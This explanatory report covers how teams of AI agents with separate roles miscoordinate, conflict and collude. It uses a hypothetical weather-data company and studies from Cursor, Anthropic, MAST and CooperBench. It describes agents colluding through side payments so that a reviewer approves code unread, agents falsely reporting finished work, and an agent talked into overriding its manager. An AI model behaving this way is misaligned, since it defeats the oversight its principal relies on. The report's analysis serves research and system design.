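# Teams of AI agents with separate roles: coordination failures, collusion and accountability

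## What a team of AI agents is, and three ways it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal, using tools. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text, like those behind chatbots. The program runs in a loop. It works out a next step, carries it out with a tool (running code, sending an email, paying an invoice), reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or something stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned, does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It also distinguishes the model from the software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, while the scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and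 services. This distinction matters because the deployer, the person or company that puts the agent to work and can switch it off, often has no control over the model but can withhold a tool or make the harness wait for a human's approval.

Words such as "plan", "want" and "collude" are shorthand when applied to AI agents. Reid and colleagues use them to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) ascribes a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict what the system will do. In this sense, an agent has an interest in an outcome when its training, instructions or rewards make its output tend to favour that outcome.

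A team of AI agents is several agents that share a task and can affect one another, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions. They can affect one another through messages, through direct calls from one program to another, or through a file that one writes and another reads. An agent's role is its part of the task together with the permissions that go with it. The joint objective is the result that the deployer set the team up to achieve. The members can all be copies of one model. Each running copy works from its own context (the text it is processing at that moment) and behaves as a separate agent.

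Hammond and colleagues give reasons for splitting work among agents that would apply to any workforce. Some subtasks have to happen separately and at the same time, a single agent in charge of everything might face an unmanageable problem, and if one agent fails the others may still succeed. Human organisations also separate duties so that nobody can both start and approve an important action, and Reid and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents. The protection depends on the approver judging the work independently of whoever did it.

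Some teams have an orchestrator, a lead agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. Commercial coding tools already work this way, starting extra agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Other teams consist of equals that coordinate through a shared message board or code repository. An orchestrator brings all the parts together, but a misreading by the orchestrator can spoil all of them. In a team of equals, there may be no agent that understands the whole task. Deliberately built teams were still rare outside coding in mid-2026, according to the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, though agents working for different people in the same firm could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

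### Four agents and a weather service

A hypothetical small company sells weather data to building firms, which use the wind forecast to decide when to hire a crane. The company buys raw forecasts from a supplier and converts them into a common format. It has four agents run the service day to day: a treasurer, a coder, a reviewer and an operations agent. Their joint objective is to keep the service accurate, available and profitable. They have no orchestrator. All four post on a shared message board, and the three technical agents also share a code repository.

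| Agent | Can see | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | Bank balance, invoices, suppliers' letters, requests for money | Pay suppliers, fund tests, pay the other agents' fees | Read or change code |
| Coder | Repository, list of wanted features, its own test results | Write code, propose a release | Approve or publish a release |
| Reviewer | Proposed code, written specification, the coder's test results | Approve or reject a release | Change code, see the live service |
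| Operations agent | Live service, error logs, customer complaints, approved releases | Publish an approved release, withdraw a published one | Change code, publish without approval |

The company is the team's principal, the party the team is meant to serve. The company reads a weekly summary and does not look at individual releases.

One day the supplier switches its wind speeds from kilometres per hour to metres per second. The coder's next release moves the service to the new feed but leaves out the conversion. Since one metre per second is 3.6 kilometres per hour, the service shows every wind speed at less than a third of its true value. Building firms hire cranes for days that look calm in the forecast but turn out to be too windy for lifting. By the time the operations agent withdraws the release, the customers have lost $100,000 in hire charges.

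No agent could have shipped that release to customers alone. The permissions worked as the company designed them, but the faulty code still went out. At least three different sequences of events would explain this.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether cooperation is desirable and how closely the agents' objectives agree. Agents that should cooperate can miscoordinate even when they share an objective, and can end up in conflict when their objectives partly differ. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting where cooperation is undesirable.

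Miscoordination, or coordination failure, is a bad joint result among agents that share a goal. Agents share a goal in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, so two agents competing for a prize that only one can win don't qualify. A standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works as long as everyone picks the same one. In the weather team, the supplier's notice about the new units arrives with an invoice. The treasurer, whose instructions concern payment, pays the invoice and files the notice. The coder works from the old specification. The reviewer checks the code against the same specification and finds that they match, and the operations agent confirms that numbers are arriving and are in a plausible range. All four agents have instructions meant to produce an accurate service, and one message on the board about the new units would have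 prevented the failure.

The same team can also fail through conflict if its agents have different incentives. Suppose the company scores the coder on the number of releases and the treasurer on the money left unspent. A trial run on the new feed would cost 500 dollars and take a day. The treasurer refuses to pay, and the coder releases without a trial. The release fails, so the company refunds its customers from the treasurer's budget and removes the release from the coder's score. Both agents end up worse off than if the treasurer had paid and the coder had waited. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome among agents with mixed motives in which somebody could be made better off without making anybody else worse off, even if the agents never quarrel. Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier.

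Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms the principal, the joint objective or third parties. Suppose the treasurer pays the coder and the reviewer a fee for every release that goes live. The reviewer approves releases without reading them, and the coder splits its work into many small releases to earn the reviewer more fees. Those extra releases are a side payment, which is anything of value, including a returned favour, that one agent gives another for colluding. The company pays for checks that never take place, and the missing conversion gets through. The collusion is explicit if the two agents arranged it in messages, and tacit if each merely adjusted to what the other did. A search of the message board would find no evidence of tacit collusion. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work well for AI agents, which can communicate very differently from humans.

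Agents on a team can collude even though the team exists to cooperate. The company wants the coder and the reviewer to work together on the service, but it wants the reviewer's verdict to be independent of the coder. The usual example of collusion involves firms in a market that ought to compete, but Hammond and colleagues also apply the term to agents with compatible interests when their cooperation is undesirable. They note that many proposals for keeping AI safe rely on one system checking another whose objective it does not share.

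The three kinds of failure need different remedies. A form with a compulsory field for units would probably have prevented the first history, but it would do nothing about the third, because a reviewer that does not read the code will not read the form either. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the result people want. A company looking only at the faulty release cannot tell which of the three caused it.

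### What the principal cannot see

Economists would call the company's position a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates work to another that has different interests and knows or does things the first cannot observe. "Agent" in this older usage means anyone who acts for someone else, such as an employee. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that teams of AI agents fit this description and that designers should borrow the economists' tools.

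The problem takes two forms. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking on the job. A reviewer's approval, for example, looks the same whether or not the reviewer examined the code. The result is moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when nobody can see one's actions and others share the consequences. With hidden information, the agent has relevant information about itself that the principal lacks before delegating anything. Just as a used-car buyer may not know that the car is bad when the seller does, a company choosing a model for the reviewer's role may be unable to tell which candidates will still check carefully after the trial period. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. In both cases the principal suffers what Rauba and colleagues call agency loss, the gap between the outcome it wanted and the outcome it gets.

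They illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A miner who works hard has a two-in-three chance of finding gold worth 2,000 dollars and otherwise finds 500 dollars' worth. With little effort, the chance of the good find drops to one in three. The owner sees the gold but not the effort. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing from working hard, so the owner pays the lowest wage possible, zero in this simplified example, and expects a profit of 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000 dollars. A bonus of 100 dollars for a good find makes the effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about 1,433 dollars. The owner still cannot see effort, but gets more of it by paying for a visible result that tends to go with it. The weather company's task is harder because its visible result, a good or bad release, comes from four agents together.

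Rauba and colleagues argue that although AI agents, unlike miners, leave logs, checking their work takes a lot of effort and still misses things. Each agent works from material that the others and the principal do not automatically receive. Even with access to a model's internal parameters, it is hard to work out what computation they carry out. The reasoning that an agent writes down may not match how it reached its decision. A human who checks every step may spend longer than the job itself would have taken, which leaves little reason to delegate it. Putting an orchestrator in charge does not remove the difficulty. The orchestrator can keep checking for longer than a human supervisor would, but only so much text fits in its context, and the company now has to consider whether it can trust the orchestrator too.

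A gap in information seems able to do harm even when agents report truthfully and their incentives are aligned. In the first history above, the treasurer shared the team's goal and concealed nothing, but it failed to pass on a fact because nothing in its instructions marked the fact as important. Rauba and colleagues accept that the gap does no harm by itself under those conditions, and their argument also needs the agents' goals to diverge. The principal-agent view is therefore a good guide to the conflict and collusion histories but a poor one to miscoordination.

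The premise about goals is more contested. Rauba and colleagues emphasise agents that covertly pursue aims such as their own survival, but goals can also diverge for more ordinary reasons, such as scoring the coder on releases. Rauba and colleagues also consider the objection that even people do not maximise their own advantage in the way economic models assume. They reply that developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise an objective, so the assumption fits AI agents better than it fits people. This is only partly convincing. The objective used in training need not be what guides an agent in a new role, and a fee will influence the reviewer only if something in its training or instructions makes fees matter to it. Only tests can settle whether AI agents respond to pay and penalties as the theory requires.

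### The team as a whole

Even if the company could watch each agent perfectly, it might still miss something, because a group can have properties that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a termite colony, which builds mounds proficiently even though a single termite may be incapable of building one. They distinguish this capability from the goal of building a mound, which predicts the colony's behavior very well but may be unreasonable to attribute to a single termite. They call the idea speculative for advanced AI agents, and in February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models.

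Neither the coder nor the reviewer can get unreviewed code published alone, but together they can. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this ability. The value of a second opinion also depends on both agents. If they run on the same model, they may share a blind spot, and the reviewer will then tend to miss the errors that the coder makes. This is a correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a prompt or their surroundings. Reid and colleagues conclude that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe, and that some harms arise from many reasonable actions, none of which is decisive.

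That complicates the question of who should answer for the 100,000 dollars. Attribution is finding which agent, at which step, caused an outcome. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Attribution may lead to the reviewer, but accountability cannot end there, because an agent has no job or reputation to lose as an employee does. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter agents whose identities are transient. One proposal is to give the agent, or whoever deploys it, something to lose. A stake, or bond, is money that a participant deposits in advance and can forfeit. Slashing is taking some or all of a stake after an evaluator has established misconduct. The evaluator is the agent, person or vote that decides whether work was acceptable or whether somebody broke a rule. In the weather team, the reviewer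 already makes such judgements, but its own conduct is in question.

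## How teams divide funding, coding and operations

The weather team can affect things outside itself only through three permissions, each held by a different agent. The treasurer can spend money. The coder can merge code, which means adding a change to the shared copy from which the company builds its releases, once the reviewer has approved it. The operations agent can deploy releases to customers, and it posts errors and complaints on the message board for the coder to fix. No agent checks the treasurer's payments before the money leaves.

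### Coding: planners, workers and reviewers

MetaGPT and ChatDev, two research systems from 2023, imitated a software company. Their agents had job titles such as product manager, programmer and tester, and passed each project along in a set order. MetaGPT organised this with standard operating procedures, the written routines a firm gives its staff (Ye and Tan, 2026, *Agent Contracts*). According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), assigning each agent a role along with a task is still the usual approach, and it lets people understand how the work is divided.

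Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, first ran its agents without separate roles. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. They also made only small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. Cursor then split its agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out.

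Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several more attempts to divide the work among agents. In one, a single lead agent had to plan, assign tasks, review and merge code, and decide when the project was finished. It began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and report that it had finished when it had not. The design Lin settled on gives a root planner the user's whole request and forbids it to write code. The root planner can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, edits its own copy of the code and sends the planner a written report of what it did, any concerns and any departures from the task. Workers do not communicate with one another and have no information about the wider project.

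Workers in this design can add changes to the shared code without another agent's approval. Cursor had tried passing all work through one agent, called an integrator, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also caused problems, since one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin instead accepts a low, steady rate of errors and recommends that an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it before release. This is reasonable for the web browser Cursor was building, which it never intended for outside users, but would be a poor choice for the weather company, where checking each change would delay only one coder and errors reach building sites.

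Cursor's next system did more checking. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a team of agents that rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. When two workers change the same file, a neutral agent now combines the changes, because workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own. Cursor also experimented with review agents that saw the worker's full record, only its output, or only the codebase, and some of them ran on different models. No single view was enough to catch everything, and Lin suspects that combining them did much to keep the quality up. But Cursor compared the old and new systems only as a whole, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the reviewers.

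Separate roles also let a company pay for an expensive model only where it needs one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the SQLite project cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both teams eventually passed the whole test suite.

A team of equals can still work if something else divides and checks the work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had sixteen agents, all running on one of Anthropic's Claude models, write a compiler without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a file to a folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second pick another. Each agent merged its own work. In two weeks the team produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

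Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. Each failing test gave an agent a task, so the tests partly replaced a planner. They also partly replaced a reviewer. Towards the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added an automatic testing pipeline to prevent this. Some agents also had standing roles, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the design. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done. For example, the weather team's coder could pass every test it had, because those tests came from the old specification.

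| Team | Who divides the work | Who merges code | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, web browser | Root planner and subplanners | Workers | Planners, from the workers' reports |
| Cursor, SQLite | Planners | Workers, with a neutral agent for clashes | Several review agents |
| Anthropic, compiler | Each agent picks its own task | Each agent | Automatic tests |
| Weather team | The company's list of wanted features | Coder, after the reviewer approves | Reviewer |

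Such teams have also worked on widely used software. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of an Anthropic model wrote more than a million lines in 11 days while rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, at a cost of about $165,000. By contrast, a late-2025 study cited in the same article found that 68% of agents in production took no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

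### Operations: a shopkeeper and its manager

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices, whereas Cursor's and Carlini's teams wrote software but served no customers. Claudius looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything. Humans also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

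Claudius had worked alone in the first phase and lost money, partly because it gave customers discounts and free items. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs so added a manager agent named Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and approved or denied requests to give customers lenient financial treatment. Claudius had to report to it in a shared message channel.

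Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The manager refused a hundred or more requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Because a refund costs the shop an item's full price and a discount costs only part of it, the fall in discounts alone is a poor measure of the manager's success.

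The business began to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the manager. Anthropic had also moved Claudius to newer models, shown it what each item in stock had cost, and required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It considers that last requirement one of the most effective changes. Because so much changed at once, the manager's exact effect is unknown.

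Anthropic found that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which is unsurprising since both ran on the same model. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large order of onions months ahead, both agents were ready to go through with it until another member of staff told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. A third agent, Clothius, was a more successful addition. It used its own tools to design and order custom clothing and other branded goods, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. The manager, by contrast, went over decisions that Claudius could already make, and made many of them the same way.

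The experiment also showed how weak a role can be when only an agent's instructions define it. During a vote on the manager's name, staff talked Claudius into announcing that an employee had become the real chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to restore the manager. Gabison and Xian warn of a similar effect among agents, whose messages can expand or reduce what another agent does on its own authority. Persuasion could not have given Claudius access to the payment interface. The weather company relies on this firmer kind of limit, with software that will not publish an unapproved release, whatever anyone posts on the message board.

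### Funding: passing a budget down a chain

In late 2025, two agents in a four-agent research team got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan start from this incident and examine eight widely used frameworks for building agents. All eight could limit the number of rounds or the running time, but none ensured that the budgets of several agents added up to what the deployer had agreed to spend.

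Their remedy is a contract for each agent. It sets out what the agent receives, what it must deliver, which tools it can use, how much it can consume, how long it has, what counts as success and what ends the job early. Consumption can be measured in dollars, tool calls or tokens, the fragments of text by which developers usually charge for a model. An orchestrator with a contract can issue subcontracts to other agents under a conservation rule, which requires that the budgets it gives out (b₁, b₂ and so on) add up to no more than its own budget, B. The same rule applies to any agent that subcontracts further, so the agents in a long chain cannot commit more in total than the company originally provided.

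Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15% of the budget for coordination and surprises, and dividing the rest equally or by the expected difficulty of each task. When an agent finishes, whatever it has not used goes into a pool with the reserve.

Suppose the weather company gives the treasurer $2,000 for the release that moves the service to the supplier's new feed. The treasurer holds back 10%, or $200, and divides the remaining $1,800 in the ratio 3:2:1, so the coder gets $900, the reviewer $600 and the operations agent $300. The coder finishes after spending $700 and returns $200, which brings the pool to $400. That isn't enough for a $500 trial of the new feed. The reviewer then finishes after spending $450 and returns $150, which brings the pool to $550, and the treasurer can fund the trial. If the operations agent spends its full $300, total spending is $700 + $450 + $500 + $300 = $1,950,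 which leaves $50.

The coder could also have subcontracted part of its job. Three helpers at $300 each would have used up its $900, leaving nothing for its own work, and the rule would have blocked a fourth. But the rule doesn't ensure that the money goes to the right things. If the company scores the treasurer on unspent money, the treasurer could still refuse to fund the trial even with $550 in the pool.

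Ye and Tan tested the scheme on small teams running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In one experiment, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer shared 100,000 tokens on each of fifty topics, and no allocation broke the conservation rule. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitoring software stopped it. That overrun is more than a 15% reserve on 100,000 tokens would cover. The software can measure what a call to a model has used only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but not the one in progress. The result therefore shows only that the budgets always added up, which simple arithmetic can guarantee, not that each agent stayed within its own. Paying an invoice is easier to control because the payment software can compare the amount with the balance before any money moves.

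In another experiment, a coder and a reviewer worked through 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The pair solved 37 problems with the limits and 42 without them. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The variance they report is so small that none of the limited runs can have reached 50,000 tokens, so the saving must have come mostly from the limit on rounds and from prompts that told the agents how much budget they had left.

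### Open networks: strangers in each role

One company owns every agent in the weather team, but in an open network the capital, the code and the computers that run the agents can belong to people who have never met. They work together through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It can run programs called smart contracts, which hold money and release it under fixed rules. Olas, one such network, uses its own token to reward developers who register code for agents, people who supply capital, and operators who run the agents. Bittensor consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work. In each subnet, miners do the work, validators score it and the owner sets the scoring rules. The network pays all of them in newly issued tokens. These payments are weak evidence that the work was useful, because the network can make them even if no customer has paid for the work.

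Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a simpler arrangement with three roles for each job. The client puts up the money, the provider does the work, and the evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. ERCs are common interfaces for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and this one is still a draft.

The weather team's treasurer could hire an outside provider this way to check the wind speed conversion. Under the specification Ethereum publishes, the job starts as open while the two sides agree on a price, say $500. The treasurer then pays the $500 into escrow, where the smart contract holds it, and the job becomes funded. The provider does the check and submits a reference to the result. After that, only the evaluator can complete the job, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the treasurer. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger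 a refund. The evaluator can be a person, an agent or a smart contract that applies a fixed test, such as whether the converter turns 10 metres per second into 36 kilometres per hour.

Once the treasurer has funded the job, it cannot take the money back on its own before the deadline, which protects a provider that has started work. However, the specification also lets the client, here the treasurer, act as evaluator, so it could look at the finished work, reject it and recover the $500. The provider also loses the payment if an independent evaluator never responds, because the money goes back to the client after the deadline. One participant in the public discussion of *ERC-8183* asked for a mode in which a single agent would be client, provider and evaluator, which would record a job without any independent check.

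Strangers also need a way to choose one another, and *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries to help them. According to Singh (2026), the identity registry records who an agent is, the reputation registry records what its clients think of it, and the validation registry records whether independent validators have checked its work. ERC-8183 recommends adding the outcome of each job to the provider's reputation record. In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's registered identity did not cover its language model, although a different model can make the agent behave quite differently. Two agents with separate identities may also run on the same model, which matters to a client who wants an independent evaluator.

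Both drafts are already in use on several blockchains, according to Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), a position paper from a company preparing to sell guarantees for such jobs. Moonbeam argues that people skip optional checks. It cites a forum participant who counted twelve resolution requests on a ledger with 96,475 registered agents. The count suggests very light use, but it is not a dispute rate, since many of those agents may never have taken a job. There is still no agreement on how providers' deposits should work or who should receive a forfeited one.

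### Separation of duties, and its limits on a shared model

At the weather company, no agent can both make and approve a release, but the treasurer both decides which invoices to pay and pays them. The company could add a check on the treasurer by requiring a second approval for any new supplier or any payment above a set amount. In Project Vend, a human gave that approval.

Separating duties works well against an agent that fails alone. A forged invoice may fool the treasurer, or an attacker may hide an instruction in a web page that the coder reads, but a second agent still has to agree before any harm is done. How much this helps depends on the share of the first agent's errors that the second one misses. Suppose that 10% of the coder's releases contain a serious fault. If the reviewer misses one fault in five, then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of releases go out with a fault. If the reviewer instead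 runs on the same model as the coder, misreads the same documents in the same way and misses four faults in five, the figure is 8%, little better than the 10% with no reviewer.

Both cases have identical permissions, so the company could not tell them apart by reading its access rules. Testing the reviewer on planted faults might not help either, because the reviewer may catch those and still miss the ones the coder tends to make. The company would have to measure how often the reviewer catches the coder's real mistakes.

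Cursor tried using a different model for some of its review agents, but this precaution may not be enough. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in its shops came from training the models to be helpful. Other developers also train their models to be helpful, so a manager built on another developer's model might have approved refunds just as readily.

A different model would not have caught the missing conversion either, because the reviewer had only the old specification to check against. The company needed a check that drew on other information. It could have sent the supplier's notices to the reviewer as well as the treasurer, or had the operations agent compare the published wind speeds with readings from an independent weather station.

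## Where coordination breaks down

In the first history of the weather team's faulty release, the supplier's notice about the new units reached the treasurer and went no further. Each agent did its own job, but the failure happened at a handover, the point where one role passes information or finished work to another. The agents downstream could not have known about the new units because they never received the notice.

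### What failed runs have in common

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, which are full records of what the agents in a team wrote and did. The traces came from seven publicly available systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, that worked on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across the systems.

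Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever went wrong without a preset list of failures. They stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure. Three experts then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were not marked by the experts.

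This work produced MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task (11.8%) | ChatDev writes a word game with a fixed list of words after the user has asked for one without |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) | One agent never tells another what format a username must have, and the logins keep failing |
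| Checking | 24% | Wrong check (9.1%), missing or partial check (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | A chess program compiles and passes review, but nobody has tested it against the rules of chess |

Cemri and colleagues count departing from the task as a design failure because they think better roles and workflows could prevent much of it. But a failure would get the same label if the model were simply bad at following instructions, so the 44% doesn't measure how much a designer could fix.

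Two repairs to ChatDev, both tested with GPT-4o, raised its success rate. In the original system, the agent playing the chief product officer could end a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Clarifying the roles so that the chief executive had the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a step that checked the program against the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Many of the existing reviewers had done only shallow checks, such as whether the code compiled, even though their instructions asked for thorough ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better checking, but many tasks still failed after either repair.

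A label shows that a behavior occurred in a run, but that behavior didn't necessarily cause the run to fail. Repeating a step is the most common failure in MAST. But in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the MAST labels to newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition is probably a normal part of exploring a problem.

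Failure studies may undercount withheld information. Withholding, as the treasurer did with the supplier's notice, makes up only 0.85% of the failures in MAST. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification of 3,211 failed runs, also lists poor information sharing among its rarest labels. Both studies worked from logs, where a false statement is much easier to spot than a missing one.

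A company could still learn a lot from its own logs without reading thousands of them. In the newer classification, a random sample of 50 failed runs included every broad category of failure, though some rare kinds appeared only in samples of 2,000 or more.

MAST is based on teams whose members share an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that belong to different owners, like those in the open networks, can fail in additional ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several failures that have no counterpart in MAST, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has the ability it needs.

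### When a team beats one agent

MAST draws on traces from models that are now old. About 44% of the traces came from GPT-4o, and the rest came from GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not fix the failures, because organisations of capable people can also fail badly when they are poorly structured.

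Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with a single agent that had the same tools and total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had an orchestrator, some debated as equals and some did both. In a fourth kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them.

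| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team, relative change | Worst kind of team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

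The 80.8% relative gain in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator can then combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft doesn't divide this way, because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the object. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the agents' messages used up budget they needed for reasoning.

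Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their own results fit this only roughly. Teams of equals still outperformed a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and teams with an orchestrator did 19.2% worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where it scored only 34.4%. The fixed budget also affected the results. Runs averaged just 4,800 tokens of reasoning, so every message between agents left less room to think. A company willing to pay extra for a team might see a different result.

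Token use can rise quickly as a team grows. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Beyond that size, both total tokens and tokens per agent increased. These figures measure only token use, so a larger team could still be worthwhile if it built something better.

### Promises that a teammate cannot check

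Two coding agents can get in each other's way even when their tasks are compatible. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. Two agents each get a different feature to add. Each works in its own copy of the code and sees only its own assignment, but can message the other at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

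Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall would be expected if each new agent brought another feature that had to work. If failures are independent, a 68.6% chance that two features both work means that each works √0.686 ≈ 83% of the time. Three features would then all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The actual rates were well below these, which suggests that the agents interfered with each other.

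Agents that could message each other made fewer clashing edits, but they did not succeed significantly more often than agents that couldn't. They spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Pairs that began with a plan had clashes in 29.4% of cases, against 51.5% for the others. Khatua and colleagues found that agents would agree on who edited which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. Two coders at the weather company could divide the converter and the display between them, and the converter could still produce metres per second while the display expected kilometres per hour.

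Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had said it would. For instance, one agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported finishing, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner, working in a separate copy of the code, could not verify the report. The remaining 26% had breakdowns in communication, such as an unanswered direct question.

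Training may teach models to distrust claims they cannot verify, which is sensible with a user who may be lying but unhelpful with a teammate whose work they cannot see. Khatua and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it. Successful pairs tended to make precise commitments, for example by giving exact line numbers or by both confirming who would do what. Rewording the instructions improved results only slightly.

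CooperBench is hard in one respect, because it merges the two agents' code only once, after both have stopped. The sixteen agents in Carlini's compiler project kept merging their work into shared code and could test the result, so a broken promise would show up while there was still time to fix it.

### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a change to the weather service takes four steps. The treasurer passes on the supplier's notice, the coder updates the specification, the coder writes the new code, and the operations agent publishes it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

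If the reviewer catches four in five of the coder's errors and the coder corrects them, the coding step succeeds 99% of the time. The other three steps still succeed 95% of the time each, so the whole chain succeeds 0.95³ × 0.99 = 85% of the time. If the reviewer checked all four steps equally well, the chain would succeed 0.99⁴ = 96% of the time.

A reviewer that shares the other agents' blind spots might catch only one error in five. If it checked just the code, the chain would succeed 0.95³ × 0.96 = 82% of the time, barely better than with no reviewer. Even if it checked all four steps, the chain would succeed 0.96⁴ = 85% of the time, the same as with an independent reviewer that checks one step.

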